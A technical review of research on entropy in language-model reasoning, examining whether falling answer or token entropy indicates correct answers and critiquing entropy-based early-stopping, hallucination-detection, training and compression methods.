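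To find out which words correspond to the peaks, they converted each peak's hidden state into the model's most probable next token. "So", "Hmm" and "Wait" were common, which suggested that peaks occur when the model reflects or changes direction. But the list varied by model, and for QwQ-32B the frequent tokens included "To", "the", "we" and "Let", which have little obvious connection with reflection.

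The reported values also raise doubts about the estimator. The similarities lie between 0 and 1, so the formula can't give a result above 1, but the paper's averages for reasoning models range from 0.06 to 4.04. The calculation must have included some rescaling or differed from the printed formula. The wide range also makes it hard to compare model families. It is also unclear what the n items are when the paper plots a curve for a single problem, because each token then supplies only one hidden state to compare with one answer.

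Qian and colleagues offer a theoretical link between information and accuracy. With entropy in bits, they show that the error rate is at most

½ [ H(Y*) − Σ_j I(Y*;h_j|h_<j) ]

where h_j is the hidden state at token j. The proof assumes that the prediction is always the most probable answer given all the hidden states, so the bound describes an ideal reader of those states. The model itself may do worse. The sum also counts only what each state adds to the earlier ones, whereas the experiment compares each state with the answer separately. Two peaks could reflect the same information twice.

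Blocking the words themselves gives more direct evidence that they matter. When Qian and colleagues prevented models from writing the tokens found at peaks, accuracy on mathematics tests fell substantially. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen other tokens had little effect. However, the peak tokens include very common words such as "So", "I", "If" and "To", while a random selection from a vocabulary of many thousands would be mostly rare words. Blocking common words could disrupt the reasoning whether or not they carry special information about the answer. The models also wrote substitutes for blocked tokens, such as "But wait" for "Wait".

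## Does low or falling answer entropy mean the answer is right?

Answer entropy falls on average as a model reasons, even if the reasoning is worthless. Low or falling entropy can still be a useful sign of correctness if the answers a model converges on tend to be right. That varies by model and task, so it has to be tested experimentally.

### Becoming more certain and becoming more correct

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues separate two effects of a reasoning step. The entropy reduction, δ_k, is the fall in answer entropy. The true-answer gain, Δ_k, is the rise in the log-probability of the right answer, y*:

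δ_k = H(Y|x, z_<k) − H(Y|x, z_≤k)

Δ_k = ln [ p(y*|x, z_≤k) / p(y*|x, z_<k) ]

Entropy can fall in every case without the right answer becoming more likely on average. For example, a model starts evenly split between two answers, then writes one of two sentences, each with probability 0.5. After one sentence the right answer has probability 0.9, and after the other it has probability 0.1. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats either way, but the log-probability of the right answer rises by 0.59 nats in the first case and falls by 1.61 in the second, an average change of −0.51.

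The right answer can also become more likely while entropy rises. If there is only one wrong answer and the right answer's probability goes from 0.01 to 0.5, its log-probability rises by 3.9 nats, and the entropy rises from 0.06 to 0.69 nats.

The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption is that the right answer gains on average when entropy falls:

E[ Δ_k | δ_k > 0 ] ≥ ε_k > 0

The average is over questions and over the chains the model writes, so individual steps can still mislead.

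Under the model's own distribution, the probability of the right answer stays the same on average from one step to the next. Because a logarithm falls more for a loss of probability than it rises for an equal gain, the average change in the right answer's log probability can't be positive. If that log probability rises on average over the steps that lower the entropy, it must fall on average over the other steps.

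In the earlier example of a model that checks its work, the answer "12" had probability 0.99 before the check. A successful check made "12" certain, and a failed one left "12" and "7" equally likely. The assumption holds if "12" is right, because entropy falls when "12" becomes more likely and rises when it becomes less likely. It fails if "7" is right, because the check usually lowers the entropy while reducing the probability of "7" to zero. The assumption therefore broadly holds for models that mostly converge on right answers, and for these models a rise in entropy should be a warning sign.

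### What training adds

Learning to predict text does not guarantee that low or falling answer entropy means the answer is right, because the text may contain reasoning that leads to wrong answers. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues argue that the link to correctness comes from later training, either on worked solutions that end in right answers or by reinforcement learning that rewards right answers. They do not prove that such training creates this link.

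They also don't test the assumption directly, because estimating the average gain at every step would take too much compute. Instead, they measure the answer entropy and the surprisal of the right answer at checkpoints along each chain, and correlate the two. A positive correlation means that the right answer tends to become more probable as the entropy falls. The table gives the average correlation for some of their sixteen models on GSM8K's school word problems and MATH's algebra problems.

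| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Base | −0.30 | −0.62 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Base | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled, 7B | Reasoning | 0.80 | −0.77 |

They compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on four datasets, and the tuned version had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. But the base version of Qwen2.5-14B had a correlation of 0.78 on GSM8K, and the R1-distilled model, which had the most training in reasoning, had the lowest correlation on MATH.

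Differences in accuracy could explain much of this pattern. When a chain converges on the right answer, entropy and the right answer's surprisal fall together, so their correlation is positive. When it converges on a wrong answer, entropy falls but the right answer's surprisal rises, so the correlation is negative. A model's average correlation therefore depends heavily on how many of its chains end in the right answer. A strong base model may get enough school problems right to have a high correlation without further training. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues similarly attribute the low figures on MATH to problems that are too hard for many of the smaller models.

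Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for the R1-distilled model, which was trained for problems like these. A length limit may explain its result instead. The experiments cut off each text at 600 tokens, while reasoning models often write thousands. The program also counted every text without a readable answer as the same "null" answer. If most continuations were cut off before they reached an answer, the entropy would be low and the right answer's probability would be tiny. Both would be higher at checkpoints where more continuations finished, which would make the correlation negative.

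A fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence that training matters. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues trained the base version of Gemma-2-2B on worked GSM8K solutions, and the correlation rose from negative to positive during training, although the model's accuracy presumably rose too. They also shuffled the tokens in each partial chain, which cut the correlation for an instruction-tuned Qwen model from 0.74 to about zero. So the correlation depends on the content of the reasoning, not just its length.

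### Entropy along the known answer

In *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, Guo (2025) had Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o solve about 5,000 MATH problems in seven subjects. A third model, Qwen3-8B, read each chain of reasoning, and Guo measured that model's uncertainty about the answer, as entropy, after every step. The average entropy fell steadily for chains that ended in the right answer. For chains that ended in a wrong answer, it stayed flat or rose in the harder subjects. In the easier subjects it sometimes fell, but it stayed above the average for correct chains. Wrong chains also tended to be longer.

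The estimator uses the known right answer, y*, which is M tokens long:

Ĥ_k = (1/M) Σ_t H(next token | x, z_≤k, y*_<t)

The program feeds the right answer to the model one token at a time and averages the entropies of the model's next-token predictions. This average differs from the answer entropy, which by the chain rule is the sum of the token entropies, averaged over the answers the model itself would give. Those answers may not include the right one.

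Suppose the right answer is 12, each digit is a token, and a chain has wrongly concluded that the answer is 75. The model gives the first digit "7" probability 0.99 and "1" probability 0.01. After "7", it gives "5" probability 1. After "1", which fits nothing in the chain, it gives all ten digits equal probability. The answer entropy is only 0.08 nats, but the estimator gives 1.18. The confident wrong conclusion looks uncertain because the program feeds the model the right answer's first digit, "1", which the model would almost never generate itself. Some of the gap between right and wrong chains could therefore arise because the measurement uses the right answer.

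The estimator can also underestimate the answer entropy. If "7" could be followed by any digit and "1" only by "2", the answer entropy would be 2.34 nats, but the estimator would give 0.03.

The figures also describe the uncertainty of Qwen3-8B, which did not write the chains. GPT-4o might be certain of a conclusion that a smaller model can't follow. Guo acknowledges as another limitation that nobody has the right answer when a model is in real use. Each published curve averages over many problems, so the study doesn't show how well the entropy along a single chain predicts whether its answer is right.

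Guo also measured the average surprisal of the right answer's tokens. It levelled off as the reasoning went on and did not consistently differ between right and wrong chains, though it was often lower for the wrong ones. Guo concludes that confidence is a poor guide to correctness. But this surprisal measures the reader's confidence in the right answer, so the reader often found the right answer more probable after a chain that ended in a wrong one. That is strange if correct chains state their conclusions, and it may point to a problem with how the program presented the answer. If the figures are sound, the entropy fell along correct chains without a matching rise in the right answer's probability.

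### Chains whose entropy never rises

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, avoids both problems by sampling answers from the model that wrote the chain. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writes one chain for each question. After every step, the same model completes the chain five times at temperature 0.7, and Zhao computes the entropy from how often each final answer appears. Zhao calls a chain monotone if its entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next.

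| Rises in entropy | GSM8K: chains | GSM8K: right | MATH-500: chains | MATH-500: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (monotone) | 898 | 93.2% | 135 | 63.7% |
| One | 302 | 86.4% | 173 | 43.4% |
| Two | 83 | 72.3% | 120 | 24.2% |
| Three or more | 36 | 63.9% | 72 | 9.7% |
| One or more | 421 | 81.7% | 365 | 30.4% |

In a pilot on 300 GSM8K questions, the total drop in entropy from the first step to the last did not predict whether the answer was right. Its rank correlation with correctness was −0.06, and the average drop was slightly larger for wrong answers (0.68 nats) than for right ones (0.59). Entropy that starts near zero can't drop far, so an easy question may have a small drop and a right answer. A hard question may have a large drop as the model settles on a wrong answer.

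Zhao concludes that it matters whether entropy falls consistently, not how far it falls. But when entropy is estimated from only five samples, its level affects how often it appears to rise. Suppose the model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at two successive steps. The true entropy hasn't changed, but the estimate will rise 27% of the time by chance. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it will rise only 5% of the time. A chain can therefore count as monotone mainly because the model was nearly certain throughout.

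In the pilot data, Zhao found that the odds of a right answer were still about 2.4 times as high for monotone chains as for other chains after controlling for chain length, question length and agreement among three sampled chains. Zhao didn't control for the average entropy along the chain, so the result can't show whether the rises in entropy themselves matter.

When Zhao used monotonicity to choose 221 of the 300 questions to answer, accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 65.2% using entropy at the final step. But final entropy did almost as well as monotonicity on the area under the risk–coverage curve, which averages the error rate over all possible cut-offs. The area was 0.311 for monotonicity, 0.313 for final entropy and 0.310 for choosing the shortest chains.

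The pilot is hard to interpret. Zhao drew its 300 questions at random from the GSM8K test set, but the model got only 63% of them right, compared with about 90% on the full set. Chance can't plausibly explain such a large difference, so something in the set-up or the grading probably changed. Three more runs with different random seeds also had higher accuracy than the pilot. In those runs, monotone chains were more accurate than the others by 8, 14 and 5 percentage points, an average of 9, compared with 22 in the pilot and 11.5 on the full test set. The advantage of monotone chains therefore seems real but smaller than in the pilot, and the result for the total drop needs repeating outside the pilot. However, a Mistral-7B test of the same size as the pilot gave a gap of 35 points.

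Zhao also found that the calibration error of log-probabilities rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth, mostly because the questions that remained were harder, not because the model became more confident. The confidence score comes from the average log-probability of the tokens in each reasoning step, which mostly measures how predictable the wording is. Zhao's conversion to a scale from 0 to 1 gave every question a confidence between 0.80 and 0.82 at the first step, where accuracy was 0.63, so the calibration error had to be about 0.18. Average confidence hardly changed at later steps, but only 25 to 42 chains had an eighth step (the paper's tables differ), and those long chains were less accurate.

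Majority voting did slightly better than monotonicity with less compute. Zhao ranked the same 300 questions by how much several complete chains agreed, and kept the top 221. The majority answer was right 70.6% of the time with three chains and 69.7% with five, compared with 68.8% for the monotone chains. Three chains took 831 tokens per question and five took 1,386, while the monotonicity method took about 1,500. The accuracies differ by only a few questions, but the results give no reason to prefer monotonicity when one can sample several complete chains. Zhao presents monotonicity as a way to check a single chain and find the step where it may have gone wrong.

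### Errors that repeat

Entropy can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model gives a wrong answer under greedy decoding and all 15 further samples have the same meaning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* cites its results, in which semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 for these errors and 0.88 for the others. If the entropy is computed from the same samples, it is zero for every self-consistent error, so no right answer can have a lower entropy and the AUROC can't exceed 0.5.

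Such errors are not rare. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) sampled ten answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each question on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. All ten answers were identical for about 12% of the model's hallucinations. All ten may have had the same meaning in more cases, since some answers could differ only in wording.

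Drawing more samples would expose some of these errors, but if a wrong answer has probability 0.99, 50 samples will still all give that answer 61% of the time.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on several differently worded versions of each right answer, so that its output would vary more and the errors would be easier to detect. They report that this made its answers differ more in meaning mainly where it was hallucinating. For the Llama model on SQuAD, the best version of this method raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.705 to 0.759, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 0.720. This entropy describes the fine-tuned model, which may not make the same errors as the original.

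Another test is whether the model repeats an error when the question is rephrased. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions, then varied the wording, the instructions and the decoding settings. With ten rephrasings, 62% of the wrong answers became right in at least one version. Another 36% stayed wrong every time, with no expression of uncertainty. When an added instruction allowed the model to reply "I don't know", that 36% fell to 4%, because the model expressed uncertainty about most of those questions at least once.

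Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed an average of 50% of the errors that persisted after rephrasing, compared with 36% of the errors that rephrasing could correct. Results varied widely between detectors, only some of which compare sampled answers. The detectors that use the model's internal states were best at detecting the persistent errors, which suggests that those states contain some information about these errors even when the model's answers agree.

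Reasoning makes errors more consistent. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on five benchmarks, with reasoning switched on and off. For each question, it estimated the probability that two wrong answers would be the same. This probability was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, rising from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on MATH-500. It was also higher when only questions on which both versions made errors were counted, in all nine comparisons with enough such questions. The increase was therefore not just a result of reasoning leaving only the hardest questions wrong.

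Entropy was still a good guide to correctness overall, because reasoning also made errors less common. For the eight models in the study, the entropy of eight sampled answers had average AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.88. The entropy of the tokens within a single answer was much less reliable, with AUROCs from 0.39 to 0.80 for the same model on different benchmarks.

On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses limit how well any such score can do. The same paper works out the limit for a model that knows some answers and guesses the rest at random. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is g, it knows a fraction K = (a − g)/(1 − g) of the answers, and the highest possible AUROC is

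K/a + ½(1 − K)g/a

At best, a certainty score ranks the right answers that were not guesses above every error and ties the lucky guesses with the errors. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, Gemma-3-12B had an accuracy of 0.386. By this formula, over half of its right answers were guesses, and no score could exceed an AUROC of 0.735. Agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.605, which is weak but should be compared with 0.735 rather than 1.

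### Stopping when entropy is low

An early-stopping rule ends a chain once further reasoning seems unnecessary. In principle, this is easier than detecting errors, because it only requires predicting whether the answer would change. Stopping therefore loses almost no accuracy when the prefix answer entropy is near zero, even if the answer is wrong.

Practical rules don't measure this entropy, since sampling many continuations would take more tokens than stopping early saves. They usually interrupt the chain and examine an immediate answer. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) describes one signal, EAT, which is the entropy of that answer's first token. The first token may be a poor guide to the rest of the answer. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) gives a programming example in which the first 20 tokens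 are only imports and function declarations, which could begin many different solutions.

Entropy can also dip briefly while the model is still undecided. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) warns that stopping rules with a fixed threshold are vulnerable to such dips. The risk grows with the number of checks. If each of 50 independent checks had a 2% chance of a misleading dip, the rule would stop too soon in 64% of chains. The paper proposes averaging the signal over several intermediate answers and looking for a lasting change with a statistical test that limits false alarms.

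Waiting until several interim answers agree does not solve the problem either. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) studied such a rule, which saved 32% of the tokens. One stop in nine committed the model to an answer that it abandoned when allowed to finish reasoning. Of these 216 stops, 155 prevented a correction, while only 16 kept a right answer that the model would otherwise have lost. The net loss was 139 right answers in roughly 1,900 stops, or about 7%. If the interim answers had reflected the true prefix entropy, so many later changes would have been unlikely. A model forced to answer early may keep giving the same provisional answer until its reasoning reaches the step that corrects it.

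Nguyen and colleagues compared ten stopping methods on five open-weight models. They recorded one full reasoning chain for each question and replayed it for every method. EntroCut uses an entropy signal, and DEER uses the model's confidence in a short trial answer. The table gives their average accuracy on mathematics and science questions.

| Model | No reasoning | EntroCut | DEER | Full reasoning |
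|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 29.7% | 57.4% | 57.3% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 46.9% | 70.0% | 68.6% | 80.2% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 29.7% | 70.9% | 71.5% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.3% | 74.1% | 74.0% | 82.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 38.1% | 77.3% | 77.3% | 82.4% |

Stopping early saved tokens but lowered accuracy for every model, by 2 to 12 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues measure this trade-off with a score that multiplies the share of the possible accuracy gain by the method's token efficiency, both relative to a rule that is given the right answers. For gpt-oss-20b, EntroCut scored 0.380, while a cautious method that kept the full accuracy scored 0.191. Entropy had no clear advantage over confidence, and no method did best in all settings.

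The rules did worse on other tasks. In programming, EntroCut lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 53.0% to 38.5%, only slightly above the 35.6% it reached without reasoning. On tests of factual accuracy, Qwen3.5-4B scored lower with EntroCut (45.9%) than without any reasoning (52.4%). But EntroCut raised the accuracy of R1-Qwen3-8B on these tests from 54.0% to 56.3%.

Choosing a better stopping point could in theory improve on full reasoning. The rule with access to the right answers, which picks the shortest reasoning budget that leads to one, reached 89.4% accuracy with gpt-oss-20b on mathematics and science. Part of its lead over full reasoning is luck, because a model that guesses at several different lengths has several chances to be right. But Nguyen and colleagues also tested randomly chosen stopping points and found that accuracy sometimes fell later in a chain by more than their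 model of sampling noise predicted. More reasoning can therefore replace a right answer with a wrong one, although none of the ten methods could reliably find the best place to stop.

### Evidence from stronger models

Nearly all these experiments used open-weight models with at most 34 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the best current models. The effect of scale is hard to predict. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that larger models in the same family tended to have a higher correlation between entropy and the right answer's surprisal. But *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* reports that *Too Consistent to Detect* found self-consistent errors stayed as common or became more common as models grew. A stronger model could make fewer errors but repeat a larger share of them.

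Commercial models have received little direct testing. Guo used GPT-4o to write chains but measured the uncertainty of a much smaller model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* examined the agreement between GPT-4.1's own answers on GPQA-Diamond. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* reports that when more than 80% of the answers agreed, the model was still wrong 48% of the time. In a related test, shuffling the options lowered the accuracy of majority answers from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement came from a bias toward certain positions in the list. The 48% is only a rough figure because the samples came from runs that students on a graduate course submitted separately, without a record of the exact model version. Both GPT models are also more than a year old.

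Repeated sampling is enough to estimate a commercial model's question-level entropy. Prefix entropy is harder to measure because it requires restarting the model partway through its reasoning, which commercial services generally don't allow.

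## Does the entropy of the reasoning text measure certainty about the answer?

Estimating answer entropy requires repeated samples, but token entropy, like log-probability, takes almost no extra compute. Researchers therefore use it to choose which parts of a reasoning chain to cut, which tokens to train on and which chains to reward. But token entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, which can be high even when the model is certain of its answer.

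Suppose a model has added up some numbers and got 12. Its next sentence is equally likely to start with "So" and state the total or start with "Wait" and check the sum. If the check nearly always confirms the total, the answer entropy is close to zero, but the token entropy is 0.69 nats. At another position, the model has written "the total is" and gives "12" probability 0.6 and "7" probability 0.4. The token entropy is slightly lower, at 0.67 nats, even though the answer depends on which number comes next.

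The sum of the token entropies in a chain, averaged over chains, equals the entropy of everything the model writes, which can be far larger than the entropy of the answer. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, found that a small reasoning model averaged 0.56 nats per token on school word problems. At that rate, the token entropies in a 500-token chain add up to 280 nats, while an even choice among ten answers has an entropy of 2.3 nats.

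### Three choices in one token

Papamichalis and Ruane split token entropy into parts. They divide the vocabulary into a "scaffold", which consists of connectives such as "wait" and "thus" and formatting tokens, and "content", which is everything else. If the scaffold tokens have total probability s, the chain rule gives an exact identity:

H = H₂(s) + s H_S + (1 − s) H_C

Here H₂(s) is the entropy of the choice between scaffold and content, H_S is the entropy of the choice among scaffold tokens, and H_C is the entropy of the choice among content tokens.

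Suppose the next token is "So" with probability 0.4, "Wait" with 0.4, "12" with 0.198 and "7" with 0.002. The total entropy is 1.07 nats. The choice of whether to write a connective contributes 0.50 nats, and the choice between the two connectives contributes 0.55. The choice between 12 and 7 contributes only 0.01, because its entropy, H_C, is 0.06 nats and is weighted by 0.2, the probability that the next token is a number.

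Token entropy and content entropy can therefore rank positions in opposite orders. Papamichalis and Ruane give an example with two positions. At the end of a thought, the model is equally likely to write a connective or not, and could use several, but the content entropy is only 0.08 nats. In the middle of a calculation, connectives are unlikely and the content entropy is 1.34 nats. The end of the thought has the higher token entropy, so a method that selects positions by token entropy would choose it despite its much lower content entropy.

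They also prove that the two rankings disagree exactly when one position has the higher H_C, the other has the higher G = H − H_C, and the gap in G is larger than the gap in H_C. In the example, G must be at least 1.26 nats higher at the end of the thought.

Content entropy still does not measure certainty about the answer. A choice between synonyms such as "total" and "sum" raises it, because both words count as content. When s is close to 1, content entropy also describes continuations the model will rarely write.

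Papamichalis and Ruane took the 20% of positions with the highest token entropy and calculated the share where that entropy came mainly from the scaffold. This share was 0% to 3% for the older GPT-2 and Pythia models, and 19% to 24% for general, coding and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5. For models trained on mathematical text or distilled from a reasoning model, it was 26% to 41%. These figures depend on which tokens count as scaffold, and none of the models had more than 3 billion parameters.

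When the R1-distilled model solved school problems, content still accounted for 62% of the average token entropy. But only 57% of the positions in the top fifth by token entropy were also in the top fifth by content entropy. Token entropy is therefore related to uncertainty about content, but it doesn't reliably identify the positions where that uncertainty is highest.

### When a connective decides the answer

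A connective can also determine what follows. Suppose "So" always leads to 12 and "Wait" always leads to 7, because the check uncovers a mistake. Once the model has written the connective, the content entropy of the number is zero. But if the two connectives are equally likely, the entropy of the answer given the question is 0.69 nats, all of it from the choice of connective.

Papamichalis and Ruane allow for this in a bound on how varied the answers can be. Let W be a copy of the chain in which a blank replaces every scaffold token. Then

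H(Y|X=x) ≤ Σ_t E[ H₂(s_t) + (1 − s_t) H_C,t ] + Λ + H(Y|X=x, W)

The last term is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading W, which is zero if W includes the answer. The leakage term, Λ, measures how much the missing connectives would help predict the rest of W. It lies between zero and Σ_t E[s_t H_S,t], the total entropy of the choices among scaffold tokens. In the example, a reader of W sees a blank followed by 12 or 7, so the leakage is 0.69 nats and the other terms are zero.

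Nobody has estimated Λ for a real model. Papamichalis and Ruane instead measured the mutual information between a connective and the first content token after it, which was 0.81 nats in the R1-distilled model. This is above zero, so some leakage must exist. Part of the 0.81 nats may come from grammar, because different connectives are followed by different words, so the figure doesn't show how often a connective changes the answer.

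Cutting reasoning chains short gives more direct evidence. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* that "wait", "maybe" and "check" were among the most common words in the high-entropy parts of a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning. They split each chain at several high-entropy points, discarded the end and had the model answer from the rest. Discarding the last segment saved 26.8% of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy on MATH-500 only from 92.8% to 92.6%. Discarding the last four saved 67.4% but lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. The model was often unsure how to continue after it had effectively settled on an answer, but some of the uncertain points affected the result.

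### Training on high-entropy tokens

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of over a million tokens of Qwen3-8B's reasoning on competition mathematics. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672 nats. The high-entropy tokens were often words such as "however", "thus" and "suppose". The researchers call these forking tokens because they can send the reasoning in different directions. The low-entropy tokens were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

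Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards normally adjusts the probability of every token in a reasoning chain based on whether the final answer was right. Wang and colleagues adjusted only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Training on all tokens | Training on the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
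| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |

Training the 8-billion-parameter model on the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results. Training on the top 20% also made responses longer, by 24% for the largest model and 61% for the 14-billion-parameter model, and this extra length may explain some of the gain. An experiment with a Llama model had a similar result, but Wang and colleagues consider it less convincing because accuracy was low with both methods.

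They also varied the sampling temperature. Raising it at forking tokens gave much better results than raising it elsewhere, and lowering it at forking tokens did more harm than lowering it elsewhere. This is weaker evidence, because lowering the temperature hardly changes a choice that is already almost certain, and raising it for the other 80% of tokens creates many more opportunities for mistakes.

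The training comparison didn't include training on a random 20% of tokens, so it couldn't show how much the choice of tokens mattered. In *Entropy Is Not Enough*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) added this control and trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times with each method. The table gives each method's average accuracy.

| Tokens used in training | AIME 2024 (text) | Five visual benchmarks |
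|---|---|---|
| All | 20.0% | 56.5% |
| Top 20% by entropy | 21.4% | 56.2% |
| Random 20% | 16.4% | 56.0% |

On text problems, training on high-entropy tokens gave better results than training on random tokens in every run. Its advantage over training on all tokens was less certain because the results of individual runs overlapped. On problems with images, choosing tokens by entropy made almost no difference.

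To find the reason, Jin and colleagues added noise to each image and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Of the tokens that were most sensitive to the image, 41% were not in the top 20% by entropy. A model can be nearly certain when it reads a number from a diagram, and the answer may still depend on that number.

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* offers a theoretical reason why training on forking tokens might work. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) uses the fact that the mutual information between a token and the reward, given the earlier text, can't exceed the token's entropy. The same limit applies to the answer:

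I(Z_t;Y|X, Z_<t) ≤ H(Z_t|X, Z_<t)

If the next token is almost certain, seeing it can't reveal much about which answer the model will give. If the token is very uncertain, seeing it might reveal a lot or nothing, as with the two versions of "So" and "Wait". High-entropy tokens are therefore a sensible place to look for decisions about the answer, but many of them won't mark one.

Papamichalis and Ruane tested whether separating content from scaffold would help in training. They rewarded token entropy in some small runs and content entropy in others, and found no significant difference in the share of problems solved within eight attempts. The models rarely got problems right, so they had little reward to learn from, and the experiment doesn't settle the question.

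### Cutting text by its entropy

If low-entropy text contributes little to the answer, removing it from a reasoning chain should not lower accuracy. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) reports that replacing up to 80% of steps with a skip marker, starting with the lowest-entropy ones, left accuracy unchanged. Removing random steps began to lower accuracy at 40%, and removing the highest-entropy steps lowered it immediately.

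The comparison may favour low-entropy steps because they are short. The 80% of steps that the method removed contained only about 40% of the tokens. Removing 40% of steps at random would remove about as much text, and accuracy began to fall at that level of random removal.

Later work found no advantage in using entropy to choose which sentences to remove. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) removed whole sentences from the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025. When at least half of the text was cut, random removal preserved 78% to 90% of the accuracy achieved with the full reasoning. Removing low-entropy sentences preserved 40% to 79%, and removing high-entropy ones preserved 60% to 89%. Across the other models and subjects tested, neither entropy-based method did significantly better than random removal.

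Papamichalis and Ruane ran a similar test on individual tokens. They kept half of each chain and had the model answer from what was left. They repeated the test after deleting the last sentence and every place where the chain stated the right answer, so that the model couldn't copy the answer. The table gives the accuracy of the R1-distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Content surprisal is the surprisal of a content token, calculated after excluding the scaffold tokens and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

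| Text kept | Original chains | Restated answers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with the highest surprisal | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| Tokens with the highest content surprisal | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| Random scattered tokens | 38.7% | 12.4% |
| Random unbroken block | 61.6% | 40.5% |
| Last half | 75.1% | 39.1% |
| Whole chain | 75.5% | 41.2% |

Scoring tokens by entropy gave results within about a point of scoring them by surprisal. With the original chains, separating content from scaffold looked like a large improvement, and keeping the last half looked almost perfect, but much of this came from copying answers restated in the chains. Once those restated answers were removed, no token-scoring method beat a random unbroken block in any of the five settings.

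The result shows that a token's entropy is a poor guide to whether the model will need that token later. It doesn't prove that the high-entropy tokens were unimportant when the model wrote them, because scattered tokens are hard to read. In addition, the program that deleted the answers searched for exact text, so it would have missed paraphrases and removed some real working.

### Even and uneven reasoning

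Other researchers use how entropy varies along the whole chain. In linguistics, the uniform information density hypothesis holds that speakers spread information evenly so that listeners can keep up. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether good reasoning also spreads information evenly. They averaged the token entropy in each step and rescaled the values within each chain from 0 to 1. They used the variance of these values to measure unevenness over the whole chain, and the number of unusually large jumps between neighbouring steps to measure local unevenness.

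Right answers tended to come from chains whose entropy changed smoothly from step to step but was uneven overall, often because it started high and ended low. An R1-distilled 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40% accuracy on AIME 2025. Choosing one of five chains by its entropy raised accuracy to 53% when the chain chosen was the smoothest, 52% when it was the most uneven overall, and 48% when it had the lowest entropy.

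The overall pattern did not hold for a Llama model on another competition, HMMT 2025, where the most uneven chains were right 18% of the time and the most even ones 27%. Smoothness gave more consistent results, but its score counts jumps without dividing by the number of steps. Short chains have fewer steps where a jump can occur, so the method may partly be selecting short chains.

The entropy of a single step is much less informative. In *InfoDensity*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026) had five models read solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step. The change in average token entropy from one step to the next identified wrong steps with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.53, which is about chance. At the level of whole solutions, correct ones tended to end at lower entropy than incorrect ones. Other models had written the solutions, so the entropy partly measured how predictable the text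 was to the five models reading it.

### Rewarding low or falling entropy

Several training methods turn these patterns into rewards, mainly to shorten reasoning. ETR, the Entropy Trend Reward of Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, uses the entropy H_t of the next token after each step t. That token is often the first word of a new step, where "So" and "Wait" compete. The method keeps a running score of the falls in entropy:

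S_t = γ S_{t−1} + (H_{t−1} − H_t), with S₁ = 0 and γ = 0.9

The entropy reward is the sum of these running scores, so early falls in entropy count for more than later ones. Adding up the falls themselves would give H₁ − H_T, which depends only on the first and last steps. For example, the reward is 1.34 if entropy goes from 1.0 to 0.4 to 0.2 nats, but 0.98 if it goes from 1.0 to 0.8 to 0.2. Only chains with right answers receive this reward, and wrong ones get a fixed penalty.

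InfoDensity replaces each step's entropy with the highest value from that step to the end. For entropies of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.6, this gives 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6, so a late rise can also increase the values for earlier steps. The method gives a high reward for a low average of these values, then multiplies the reward by a factor that favours short responses. Again, it rewards only right answers.

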